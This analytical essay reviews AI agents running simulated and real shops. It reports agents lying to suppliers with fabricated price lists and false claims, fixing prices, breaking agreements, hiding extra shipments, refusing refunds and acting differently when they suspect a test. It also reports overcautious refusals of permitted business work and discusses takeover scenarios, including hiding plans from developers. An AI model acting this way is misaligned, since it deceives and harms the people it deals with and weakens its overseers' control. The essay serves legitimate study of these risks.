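In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 played six arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in every game and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one.

Sol's conduct was mixed. Vending Times reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. But when Opus 5 became a wholesaler and offered bulk discounts to rivals who kept their retail prices where it wanted them, Sol refused the offer and repeatedly complained to the management.

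Opus 5 at first rejected collusion on ethical grounds, and at one point noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it. It later suggested that the agents divide up the products instead, reasoning that this wouldn't be an anticompetitive agreement, but US law generally bans that too. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (Miranda, 2026) describes an email in which Opus 5 proposed ending a price war while it planned to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products. Opus 5 also told a supplier that it had opened a box in person and found the wrong goods, and the supplier sent 72 free units.

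Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 a truce for the whole year, broke it 12 days later and waited a week before confessing. The delay matters because secret undercutting is profitable only until the competitor notices.

Suppose two vending machines sell the same cola, each owner pays $1.00 a can, and customers buy 20 cans a day. If both owners charge $2.50, each sells ten cans and makes $15 a day. If one quietly drops the price to $2.40 and takes all the customers, that owner makes $28 a day, or an extra $91 over a week. But if the other retaliates and both prices fall to $1.50, each makes only $5 a day. After ten days at that price, the first owner has lost $100 compared with charging $2.50, which is more than the $91 gained.

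Opus 5 finished second in the arena with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Some news reports suggested that it had won. TechRepublic and Vending Times both gave $11,182 as its average balance in the competition, but that is its score from solo runs. TechRepublic also reported that Sol won, which would be impossible if Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 and Sol about $7,400.

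Sol also won while treating its customers far better. It paid $655 in refunds over the six games, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance, so Opus 5 saved very little by refusing to pay.

### No cartels, but more lies to suppliers

Two months later, Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding roughly thirty times and rejected it each time, according to Andon Labs. Its rivals in four arena games, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, didn't collude either. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930.

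Opus 5.5 lost less to competition than Opus 5 had. Its arena balance was 88% of its solo score, while Opus 5's was about 63%. The two models faced different rivals, so this doesn't prove that refusing to collude is better for business, but it gives no sign that refusing cost Opus 5.5 much money.

Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, sometimes with great care. On day 200 of a solo run, it sent a new supplier a list of prices its previous distributor had supposedly charged for more than ten products. Every price was between 78% and 80% of what it had really paid. It listed a can of Coca-Cola at $0.95, for example, when it had paid about $1.20. It had calculated the false prices from the real ones. Its reasoning put the real prices at about 1.2 times a benchmark and set a target of 0.95 times that benchmark, which is about 79% of the real prices. It also claimed to have dealt with the distributor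 for months, when it had been about three weeks.

This is nearly the opposite of what the ordering argument implies. An agent that lied well but managed badly might invent a single low price and contradict it in the next email. Opus 5.5 had to keep track of what it really paid for each item in order to lie consistently about all of them.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and went on selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds. When suppliers sent the same order twice by mistake, it hid the extra shipment and wrote in its notes that this was its policy. An agent that keeps such a note can go on deceiving people long after the original decision has left its context window.

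### Does deception pay?

Individual lies often worked. Opus 4.6 got its 40% discount, and Opus 5 got its 72 free units. In July, Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* quoted Andon Labs calling Opus 5 "the best AI capitalist we've tested". By September, GPT-6 Astra had beaten Opus 5's solo score by more than $4,300 without any lies that Andon Labs could find.

The table sets the conduct of eight models beside their earnings. Solo balances are averages over five or six runs.

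| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not available | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | Lied to suppliers, colluded, broke 11 agreements |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | Paid refunds, broke two agreements |
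| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Not available | Lied to suppliers, colluded |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Not available | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The three models that Andon Labs hadn't caught lying to suppliers averaged $10,886 in solo runs, compared with $10,680 for the five it had caught. Adding Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would change this comparison little, because one lied, the other didn't, and neither made the top ten in September, when the tenth-place score was $7,343.

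These averages cover too few models to show whether lying helps. The three honest models all come from OpenAI, so anything else OpenAI does differently could explain their earnings. The models also differ in general ability. Astra may earn more than GPT-6 Sol because it is larger and more expensive, and it might earn even more if it lied. A better test would run one model many times, add an instruction never to make false claims in half of the runs, and compare the balances.

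The table shows that an agent can do well in this game without deceiving people. That is a fairly strong result because dishonesty carries little risk in the game. Management never punishes anyone, and a supplier can't check a quote with a competitor. A real shopkeeper who cheated every wholesaler and refused every refund would probably lose both suppliers and customers within a year.

### Sixty-four stated fabrications

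Few of the AI Village's goals involved making a profit, but its agents made false claims too. AI Village reports that its organizers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did so. For example, agents gave fake web addresses or reported actions they had never taken.

The true rate of deception could be much higher, because a summary can leave out a telling sentence and agents often made false claims without stating any intention to. Most of the roughly 300 emails that the village's Claude agents tried to send contained such claims. Counted as one case each, those emails alone would come to more than twice the 64 cases.

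AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* avoids calling these claims lies, because nobody knows what the agents intended. Some of them probably would be lies under Andon Labs' rule, since an agent with a charity's refusal still in its context window could see that the charity wasn't using its tool. The village's count requires a stated intention, so it can't be used to judge whether agents lie more in a simulated shop than in open-ended work.

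Many of the 64 cases also look different from Opus 5.5's price list. A made-up web address or a false report of finished work hides a gap in the agent's own work. The agent needs no plan or records to do this, and anyone who clicks the link will find out that the address is fake. If this kind of deception appears early, people have a fair chance of noticing it.

### Fooling other agents

The village's organizers also tested deception directly. They asked 12 agents to build a role-playing computer game together, and each agent secretly rolled a die at the start of the day. Any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip references to eggs into the game without the others noticing. The others could vote out anyone they caught. An ordinary six-sided die would produce two saboteurs on an average day.

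Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fooled the rest of the group, and both needed a second attempt. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky credits them with learning from their own and other agents' failures. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to.

GPT-5.1 had a secret task for a single day and still lost track of it, which shows that poor organization can make an agent fail at deception. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, even though it had rejected collusion in Vending-Bench on principle, so it could evidently deceive people when a game called for it. We therefore can't conclude from an older model's honesty in a shop that it lacked the skill to lie.

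Agents have been much worse at spotting lies than at telling them. Opus 4.8 paid thousands of dollars to fraudsters, and journalists used forged documents to talk the newsroom's shop agent into giving its stock away, even though it had already identified the documents as fake. Other agents in the village treated o3's invented contact list as real for hours. This gullibility also makes the liars look more skilful than they are. The suppliers in Vending-Bench are simulated, and a human wholesaler might have asked for an invoice before matching the prices Opus 5.5 quoted.

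Part of the gap exists because a liar already knows the truth and only has to write something plausible, while the person or agent being deceived has to suspect a problem, find independent evidence and act on it. The saboteur game was easier for the agents being deceived because they knew someone might be cheating and could inspect the shared game for eggs.

Models that lie well aren't always gullible, though. Opus 4.7 lied far more than Opus 4.8 but lost only about a thirtieth as much to scams. A model that is good at commerce may be better at both lying and spotting scams, because knowing wholesale prices helps it invent a believable quote and recognize an absurd one.

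### Which ability came first?

Agents told simple lies before they could manage well, roughly as the argument predicts. In 2025, the GPT-5 shop agent stuck to its story about a nonexistent ordering program when none of Andon Labs' real machines had made a meaningful profit. More elaborate deception, with cartels and false price histories, appeared in Vending-Bench with Opus 4.6, which also finished the simulated year with sixteen times its starting money. At least in a small simulated business, deception and management seem to have improved together, or so close together that it is hard to tell which came first.

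The prompt makes the agents' conduct look worse than it would in most jobs. Andon Labs tells each agent it will be judged only on its bank balance, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation. An employer who also cared about honesty would probably see fewer lies, just as one sentence forbidding fraud stopped the inflated coffee trades in CoffeeBench. Astra had proposed those trades, so its clean record in Vending-Bench doesn't mean it is honest everywhere.

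The prompt matters less for the order in which abilities appear, because an instruction to maximize profit can only bring out a skill that a model already has. Older models with gentler instructions may have been able to deceive much earlier than their conduct suggests, which would support the argument that agents can deceive before they can manage.

Results from real businesses, where management is harder, better support the claim that agents deceive before they can manage. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, in which three models each started five companies with $1,000 apiece. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have yet. It made one sale and lost an average of $256 per business, the largest loss of the three. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a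 false birth date and made 11 of the 12 sales, but it still lost $203 per business.

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, $89 per business, because it spent little. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the losses are weak evidence of how these companies would have done in a year. But it is easier to type a false birth date than to find enough customers to cover advertising, which no model did.

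## How well do these experiments measure what agents can do?

The experiments show fairly well the kinds of mistakes agents make, but they give only a rough idea of how capable the agents are. Crude set-ups, hostile customers and refusals of some tasks can make agents look worse than they are. Human help, curious customers and trusting simulated suppliers can make them look better. A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can also change its results, as probably happened with Claude Fable 5.2.

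### Why agents may be better than their results

Elicitation is the effort researchers put into prompts, tools and set-up so that a test shows the best a model can do. Most of these experiments involved little of it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an extreme case. The company gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. An instruction to check progress every hour and try something new might have prevented this, so the result is poor evidence of what the models could earn with better elicitation.

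Some agents also had to work with awkward tools. Agents in the AI Village use websites designed for people, and they can lose hours to a misplaced click. In CEO-Bench, an agent runs its simulated company by writing code, with 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, according to The Decoder. That suits models that are good at programming. The village's results probably understate what the same agents could do for a business whose bank and suppliers accept instructions from software.

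A business famous for its AI manager attracts people who want to trick it. One customer emailed Mona, the café's manager, claiming to have a 99% discount and asking how to use it. Mona, then running on Gemini, explained how to get a barista to apply it. Petersson described this in a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair and said such behaviour was one reason Andon Labs replaced Gemini. A manager should be able to refuse a 99% discount, but few cafés get such requests.

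Weak models are a less convincing explanation for the poor results. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model, but the shop still did not succeed after moving to Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.2. All fifteen companies in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money, even though they ran on very recent models.

Some of the losses in that test may reflect what models were unwilling to do. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. It filed 21 requests for human help, which the rules did not allow, and turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

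The café's second model, GPT-5.5, was also reluctant to take chances. It refused when an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers offered to promote the café in exchange for something free. Petersson thought the offer might have been worth accepting, and speculated that training against manipulation had made the model too suspicious. Profit alone doesn't show whether a model was unable to do something or just unwilling. The difference matters because other instructions or training might remove the reluctance.

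Safety filters can have a similar effect from outside the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that prompts flagged by Anthropic's filters never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered them instead, while outside developers usually got a refusal. An order for crisps is unlikely to trigger a filter, so the filters probably had little effect on the shops, but they could distort tests of broader work.

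### Why agents may be worse than their results

Human help and money hide some of the agents' failures. For example, Andon Labs has probably paid some of the San Francisco shop's bills from outside Luna's account. Petersson's slides show that the shop took in $17,194 between 4 March and 22 June while its balance fell by about $33,400, so roughly $50,600 left the account. But three months' rent, ten weeks' wages, the goods sold and $15,744 in model fees would come to nearly $60,000, even without the cost of fitting out the shop.

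Curiosity also raises early sales. Newspaper coverage was bringing in customers during the café's first two weeks, the period on which PYMNTS based its claim that business had boomed. The AI Village's fundraisers had a similar advantage because an audience was already following them.

Running a business in Vending-Bench is easier than in reality because suppliers are trusting and the agent doesn't have to find customers. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in Vending-Bench, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales when it had to find real customers.

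Models' training data may also include information about the test. The first Vending-Bench paper appeared in February 2025. Andon Labs has since published the second version's instructions, including the agent's name and the machine's address, and has publicly described negotiation as the key to success. A model trained on this material could bargain hard and keep a second supplier ready without having to work out those strategies during the test.

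Developers can also train models specifically for business. Petersson linked Opus 4.8's poor score to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of training meant to develop business skills. Anthropic had described this in its system card, a report published with a model. If this explanation is right, scores partly depend on how much practice a model has had. Practice can create real skill, so it makes a score misleading only when that skill doesn't carry over to other businesses. The gap between simulated and real results is some reason to suspect that it often doesn't.

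### Fable 5.2 suspects a test

During its simulated year, Fable 5.2 repeatedly questioned whether it was in a test. 新智元, relaying a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model had read the benchmark's paper. It recalled that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, which are the main parts of the formula that simulates customers. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, interpreted customer complaints as test questions, and doubted that the people it traded with were real.

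Fable 5.2 was largely right, since the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, closures and refund demands by design. But its orders were too small to get wholesale prices, and it came twelfth, with about 58% of Gemini 4 Carbon's balance.

Remembering the formula for how sales respond to price should have been an advantage, because an agent can try several prices and calculate the best one, although it still has to discover the numbers for each product. But an agent that suspects suppliers are traps can easily lose more from that suspicion than it gains from knowing the formula.

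Suppose an order of 120 cans costs $162 and the cans sell for $300. An agent that thinks one supplier in ten will take the money and deliver nothing expects to gain $108 on average. If it thinks four in ten will do this, it expects only $18, which hardly justifies risking a third of its starting cash. Two agents could be equally good at pricing, bargaining and keeping records, but place very different orders because they disagree about how many suppliers will cheat them.

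Fable 5.2's score therefore depends on both its business skill and its guesses about what the testers had planned. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the result, but nobody has measured how much. To find out, researchers could run Fable 5.2 many times, tell it in half of the runs that most suppliers are honest, and compare the balances.

The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a similar experiment on a different task, one that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and these figures cover only one environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. The result for Fable 5.1 also suggests that its even lower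 Vending-Bench score had some other cause.

A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily earn less. In automated safety audits, Anthropic's researchers looked inside its models and found signs that they thought they were being tested and let this affect a real choice. These signs appeared in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released with Fable 5.2, and in 32% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 nevertheless earned more than Fable 5.2 in Vending-Bench. A model that thinks its customers are imaginary might even earn more by refusing to pay refunds. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about how recognizing a test changes what its models do, in either direction.

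Other evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 is more capable than its twelfth place after a year with simulated customers implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends it for difficult, very complex or long tasks. In Make Me a Million-Bench, where agents had to find real customers, it made 11 of the 12 sales. This result is modest evidence, because Fable 5.2 had only two rivals and one of them barely tried to sell anything.

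### Five runs, one shop

Most scores in Vending-Bench come from five or six runs, which is too few to rank models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, plus or minus $2,094. If that margin is the standard deviation of five runs, Opus 5's true average probably lies between about $8,600 and $13,800. If it is the standard error, the range is about $5,400 to $17,000, which includes both Gemini 3 Pro's score and GPT-6 Astra's.

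Small samples can also miss rare disasters. A model that goes bankrupt in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of completing five runs without a bankruptcy, and an owner would care a great deal about that risk. Luck can't explain the general improvement since early 2025, however, because the improvement is large and many models from different companies have improved together.

Real businesses provide even smaller samples. Andon Labs has one shop and one café, and it changed the models in both while other conditions were also changing. Gemini ran the café during the publicity around its opening, and GPT-5.5 took over after the publicity had faded, so Petersson warns that their results are hard to compare. The shop had used three models by late June. If its sales had risen in May, nobody could have told whether a better model, warmer weather or a newspaper article was the cause.

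Make Me a Million-Bench is better in this respect, because each model ran five companies over the same 77 hours, but a single company can still change a model's result. One of Fable 5.2's companies, Same Day Funeral Programs, lost $503, about half of the model's total loss, according to figures from Andon Labs. Without that company, Fable 5.2's average loss would have been $128 per company instead of $203. The difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost $89 on average, could easily be due to chance.

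The AI Village usually runs one instance of each agent, which keeps notes on its experiences as it goes. If an agent records a false belief in its first week and acts on it for a month, the organizers can't tell whether the model is prone to such beliefs or this one arose by chance. To find out, they would need to run several copies of the agent starting from the same notes.

### Comparisons with people

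These experiments have almost no human baseline, meaning the result of people doing the same task under the same conditions. Vending-Bench has only one person's five-hour session and Andon Labs' own estimate of what a good player could earn. Petersson told Fortune that humans probably couldn't do much better than Anthropic's office agent. Anthropic could test this by letting a person run the machine for a few months.

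Make Me a Million-Bench allows one rough comparison. Faisal reports that 1.7% of people who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 1.7%, Fable 5.2's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks. At the human rate, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales, and chance alone would very rarely lower that to 11.

The extra 15 sales would have brought in about $940, assuming the same average price. Fable 5.2's five companies lost about $1,015 in total, so they would almost have broken even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. That makes the gap look fairly small, but the comparison is with established businesses, which have had years to improve their websites. Most people who try to launch five companies in 77 hours would probably do much worse than 4%.

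Luna's shop and Mona's café both stayed open for more than six months, but that is little evidence of the agents' competence. Most new businesses last that long. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures have long shown that roughly a fifth of new workplaces close within a year and about half within five years. A human owner also usually has to close when the money runs out, whereas Andon Labs can keep a loss-making shop open for research or publicity.

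Early losses don't prove incompetence either, because many businesses that eventually succeed lose money in their first year. Judging an agent's competence requires comparing its losses with what a competent person would have lost in the same premises with the same budget.

### The company behind much of the evidence

Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench and runs both the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café, has a commercial interest in how people see AI managers. The companies in Make Me a Million-Bench ran on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for autonomous companies. Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close, which suits its commercial interest.

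Andon Labs works closely with the developers whose models it tests. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Andon Labs' founders, notes the company's role as an outside evaluator in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This relationship gives Andon Labs access to new models but might also make it reluctant to offend a developer.

Andon Labs has published its agents' losses, lies and price-fixing, and has reported that some new models did worse than older ones. Its choice of examples may bias the evidence more than any reluctance to report failures. An agent that orders 120 eggs for a café with no stove gets more attention than one that correctly orders milk every week, so the published examples probably make agents seem stranger than they usually are.

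Epoch AI takes its Vending-Bench 2 results from Andon Labs' own leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check. But other researchers built CEO-Bench, AutoVend and CoffeeBench, and also found that a few strong models can run simulated businesses profitably while others do badly.

Bottleneck Labs' test supports the finding that agents do poorly at running real businesses. Its seven agents earned nothing and spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on model fees. One sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all. The broad findings therefore don't depend on Andon Labs' experiments, but those experiments provide most of the evidence from shops and cafés that stay open for months.

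### A better study

The most useful study would have people and agents run the same kind of business. Researchers could place 20 vending machines in similar offices, assign half of them at random to agents and half to people with some retail experience, and give each manager the same cash for a year. Customers seldom know who manages a vending machine, so neither group would gain sales from curiosity or lose money to pranks. The accounts should include rent, wages and model fees, and researchers should record every time someone helps a manager or blocks a decision.

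Agents would also need proper preparation. A team could spend a fixed amount of time and money improving each model's tools and instructions on practice machines, then leave them unchanged during the experiment. If the agents still lost to people, poor tools or instructions would be a much less plausible explanation.

Simulations could use unpublished rules, different products and many more runs. Suppose two models' true average balances differ by $1,000, and each model's balance typically varies by about $1,200 between runs. Researchers would need around 23 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the fees Andon Labs reported in September, 23 runs would cost about $2,400 with GPT-6 Sol and $18,600 with GPT-6 Astra, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

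Petersson is trying to combine the realism of a shop with the repeatability of a simulation by copying moments from real businesses. Andon Labs also has agents running radio stations. In June, a Gemini agent played "Erika", a marching song of the German army under the Nazis, because a listener asked for it. The company then replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

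Those trials measured what had been only an anecdote, and an agent is less likely to suspect a test if its emails and accounts come from a real business. The method works best for single decisions, such as whether to accept a forged discount. Once an agent makes a different choice from the original, the simulation has to generate the responses of customers and suppliers, and it becomes less realistic the longer it runs past the copied moment.

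## How far is running a shop from acquiring power?

Running a shop tests only a small part of what acquiring power would take. Agents have managed small budgets for up to a simulated year, but nobody knows whether one could keep thousands of people loyal, hide a plan for years or withstand a government. Some researchers think the remaining gap is very large, and others think AI systems could close it within a few years. There is also an argument that a system could gain power without ever becoming good at running an organization.

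### What power demands that a shop doesn't

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. That November, he opened a lecture series in Toronto with a warning about AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

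The US military has about 1.3 million people on active duty and spends more than $800 billion a year. Luna's shop started with $100,000 and had a staff of three. A system that took power would have to withstand existing armies or make sure nobody used them against it, though it wouldn't need its own army.

| Demand | In the shops | In gaining and keeping power | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few employees, up to $100,000 | Control of large institutions, or of machines that could replace them | Only at small scale |
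| Duration | A simulated year, or eight months in a real shop | Many years, with no final day | Partly |
| Staff loyalty | Paid staff whose legal employer is Andon Labs | Helpers who stay loyal when helping is dangerous | No |
| Legal standing | Andon Labs signs the leases | Holding property and making contracts, or managing without them | No |
| Secrecy | Lies to suppliers, in logs that researchers read | Hiding a plan from developers, auditors and police | Barely |
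| Opponents who adapt | Pranksters, journalists, rival agents | Governments, banks and security firms | Partly, and agents often lost |

Staff loyalty hardly matters in a shop. When one of Luna's clerks ignored an instruction to check something in the back, the shop lost nothing. But a helper in an illegal plan could go to the police, so an agent would have to judge whom to trust and give those people strong reasons to stay. No experiment has required an agent to do this.

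Agents have also never had to operate without a legal owner. Luna can't hold a lease or a bank account in its own name, so if Andon Labs closed the account, Luna would have no lawful way to object. A system trying to gain power would need people or companies to act for it, and each could refuse, steal the money or report the system.

Secrecy conflicts with the way agents stay organized. The most successful agents in YC-Bench, the simulated start-up, constantly rewrote their notes. An agent planning to take power could lose track of its plan without notes, but keeping them would leave evidence for anyone who read its files. Mistakes would also be harder to recover from than in a shop. A café that orders too many gloves loses a little money, whereas a single discovery might end a plot. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting through each week undiscovered, its chance of lasting two years would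 be 0.99^104, or about 35%.

The closest thing to a determined opponent in these experiments was a newsroom whose journalists tried different approaches until one worked. A government could do the same with far more people. It could also freeze the agent's money or cut off its computers while the agent was still deciding what to believe.

### The case that the gap is wide

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and think people can limit its power even as its capability grows. On their view, an AI system would have to prove itself reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. They give the example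 of a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it.

The evidence from AI-run shops supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case, though their case isn't based on it. A shop is among the simplest real enterprises, and Luna couldn't reliably staff one that had three employees. An agent that can't earn enough to pay a shop's rent in a wealthy part of San Francisco seems unlikely to finance a campaign against a government. This evidence is weaker than it was in 2025, however, because the best agents can now run a single simulated vending machine for a year without collapsing.

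People also don't always wait for proof of reliability. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that none of its vending machines had made a meaningful profit. Eight months later it gave agents a shop and a café as an experiment, and accepted the losses. A company that feared falling behind its competitors might take a similar risk with something more important than a shop or a café.

The argument also assumes that a dangerous system would misbehave in its minor jobs. A robot that steals paperclips reveals its fault at once, but a system planning a treacherous turn would do its minor jobs well until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. Today's shop agents are too erratic to build a record of good behaviour that could falsely reassure us, but that protection disappears as they become more reliable.

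### The case that it is closing fast

Bad results from early shops are also consistent with a very different forecast. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, begins in mid-2025 with unreliable agents that bungle everyday tasks. By the end of 2027, it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost everything. Progress is this fast because AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, without first having to run larger and larger shops.

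Christiano expects something similar. Wells reports that the first Toronto lecture opened with the statement that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Christiano called the field's course over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" and said it resembled what we might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened.

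Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Christiano thought the risk of takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligent system built at full speed would have a more than 30% chance of taking over within the year.

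These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. But outsiders can examine part of the reasoning, the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, the nonprofit that measures agents' time horizons, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic doing so. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmark scores as they did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

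The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Christiano's three years would contain nearly six years of progress at the old pace if the rate held at 1.9 times that pace, and about four if it held at 1.4 times.

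Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR saw it first. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

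Faster progress in research hasn't produced equally fast progress in running a shop. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released near the end of the period of fast improvement, did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench. This is only modest evidence that the two abilities improve at different rates, because Fable 5.2 suspected it was being tested. Still, forecasts of organizational competence can't simply use METR's multiplier.

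### Drawing a line through the vending machine scores

The Vending-Bench scores seem to offer a more direct forecast. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 in September 2026, compared with the roughly $63,000 that the simulation's designers think a good strategy could earn. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, which rises by $822 a month. If progress continues along it, the time needed to reach $63,000 is:

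($63,000 − $15,515) / $822 ≈ 58 months

That would be July 2031. But the top score also nearly tripled in the ten months before September, from $5,478 to $15,515, which is growth of about 11% a month. If that rate continues, the calculation becomes:

ln(63,000 / 15,515) / ln(1.11) ≈ 13.4 months

This would bring the top score to $63,000 in late 2027, more than three and a half years earlier. Both forecasts use the same benchmark and starting score, and differ only in whether the monthly gain is a fixed dollar amount or a fixed percentage.

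The line fits past record scores with an R² of 0.95, but many smooth lines and curves would also fit closely, because record scores can only go up. The rise of $822 a month may also not last. Andon Labs fits a steeper line, of $1,047 a month, to Chinese models and projects that they will overtake Western ones in October 2027. If they did, the record would start to rise faster.

So far, the top score has risen more slowly than either forecast. Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November with $16,484. For that date, two months after Astra's score, the straight line predicts about $17,200 and the growth rate about $19,100. The shortfall from the straight line is smaller than the margin on Astra's score, so it may mean nothing, but the result doesn't support the faster forecast.

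Neither date is an estimate of when a system could take power. Many people could probably learn to manage one vending machine as well as an agent that earned $63,000, but almost none of them could take over a country. The simulation has no employees to keep loyal, no courts and no police, so even a perfect score would leave most of the demands in the table untested. Growth must also slow as agents approach the ceiling, because the simulated customers will buy a limited number of drinks.

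The dates aren't even a lower limit, because a model could become dangerous through research or hacking while remaining a mediocre trader, as Fable 5.2 is by its score. Conversely, developers could train a model on thousands of simulated vending machines until it reached $63,000, without making it any better at managing people. Forecasting takeover competence would require repeated measurements of the abilities a takeover needs, and nobody has yet measured loyalty or legal standing.

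### Could a system do without organization?

Some routes to power seem to require much less organizational competence than building a business does. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it. If that is right, Luna's trouble with rotas may be weak evidence of how dangerous a later system will be. The important question is whether such a system would do without organization or merely use organizations that people had already built.

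A system that did its developer's AI research would be in the second position. The developer already has buildings, electricity, lawyers and a payroll, so the system wouldn't have to set these up. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems gain power mainly because people trust them and keep giving them more to do, and they turn on people only after they control enough machines. Even then, the systems would eventually need organizational skill, because once people no longer ran the power stations and chip factories, the systems would have to run them without human help of the kind Andon Labs provides.

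Hacking could give a system money or access without customers or staff. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) confirms that Anthropic's models have broken into real outside systems during security tests. But breaking in is a task with a clear end, like opening a shop. Keeping control would be more like running one, because the agent would have to notice and respond to each change for as long as defenders kept investigating and repairing their systems.

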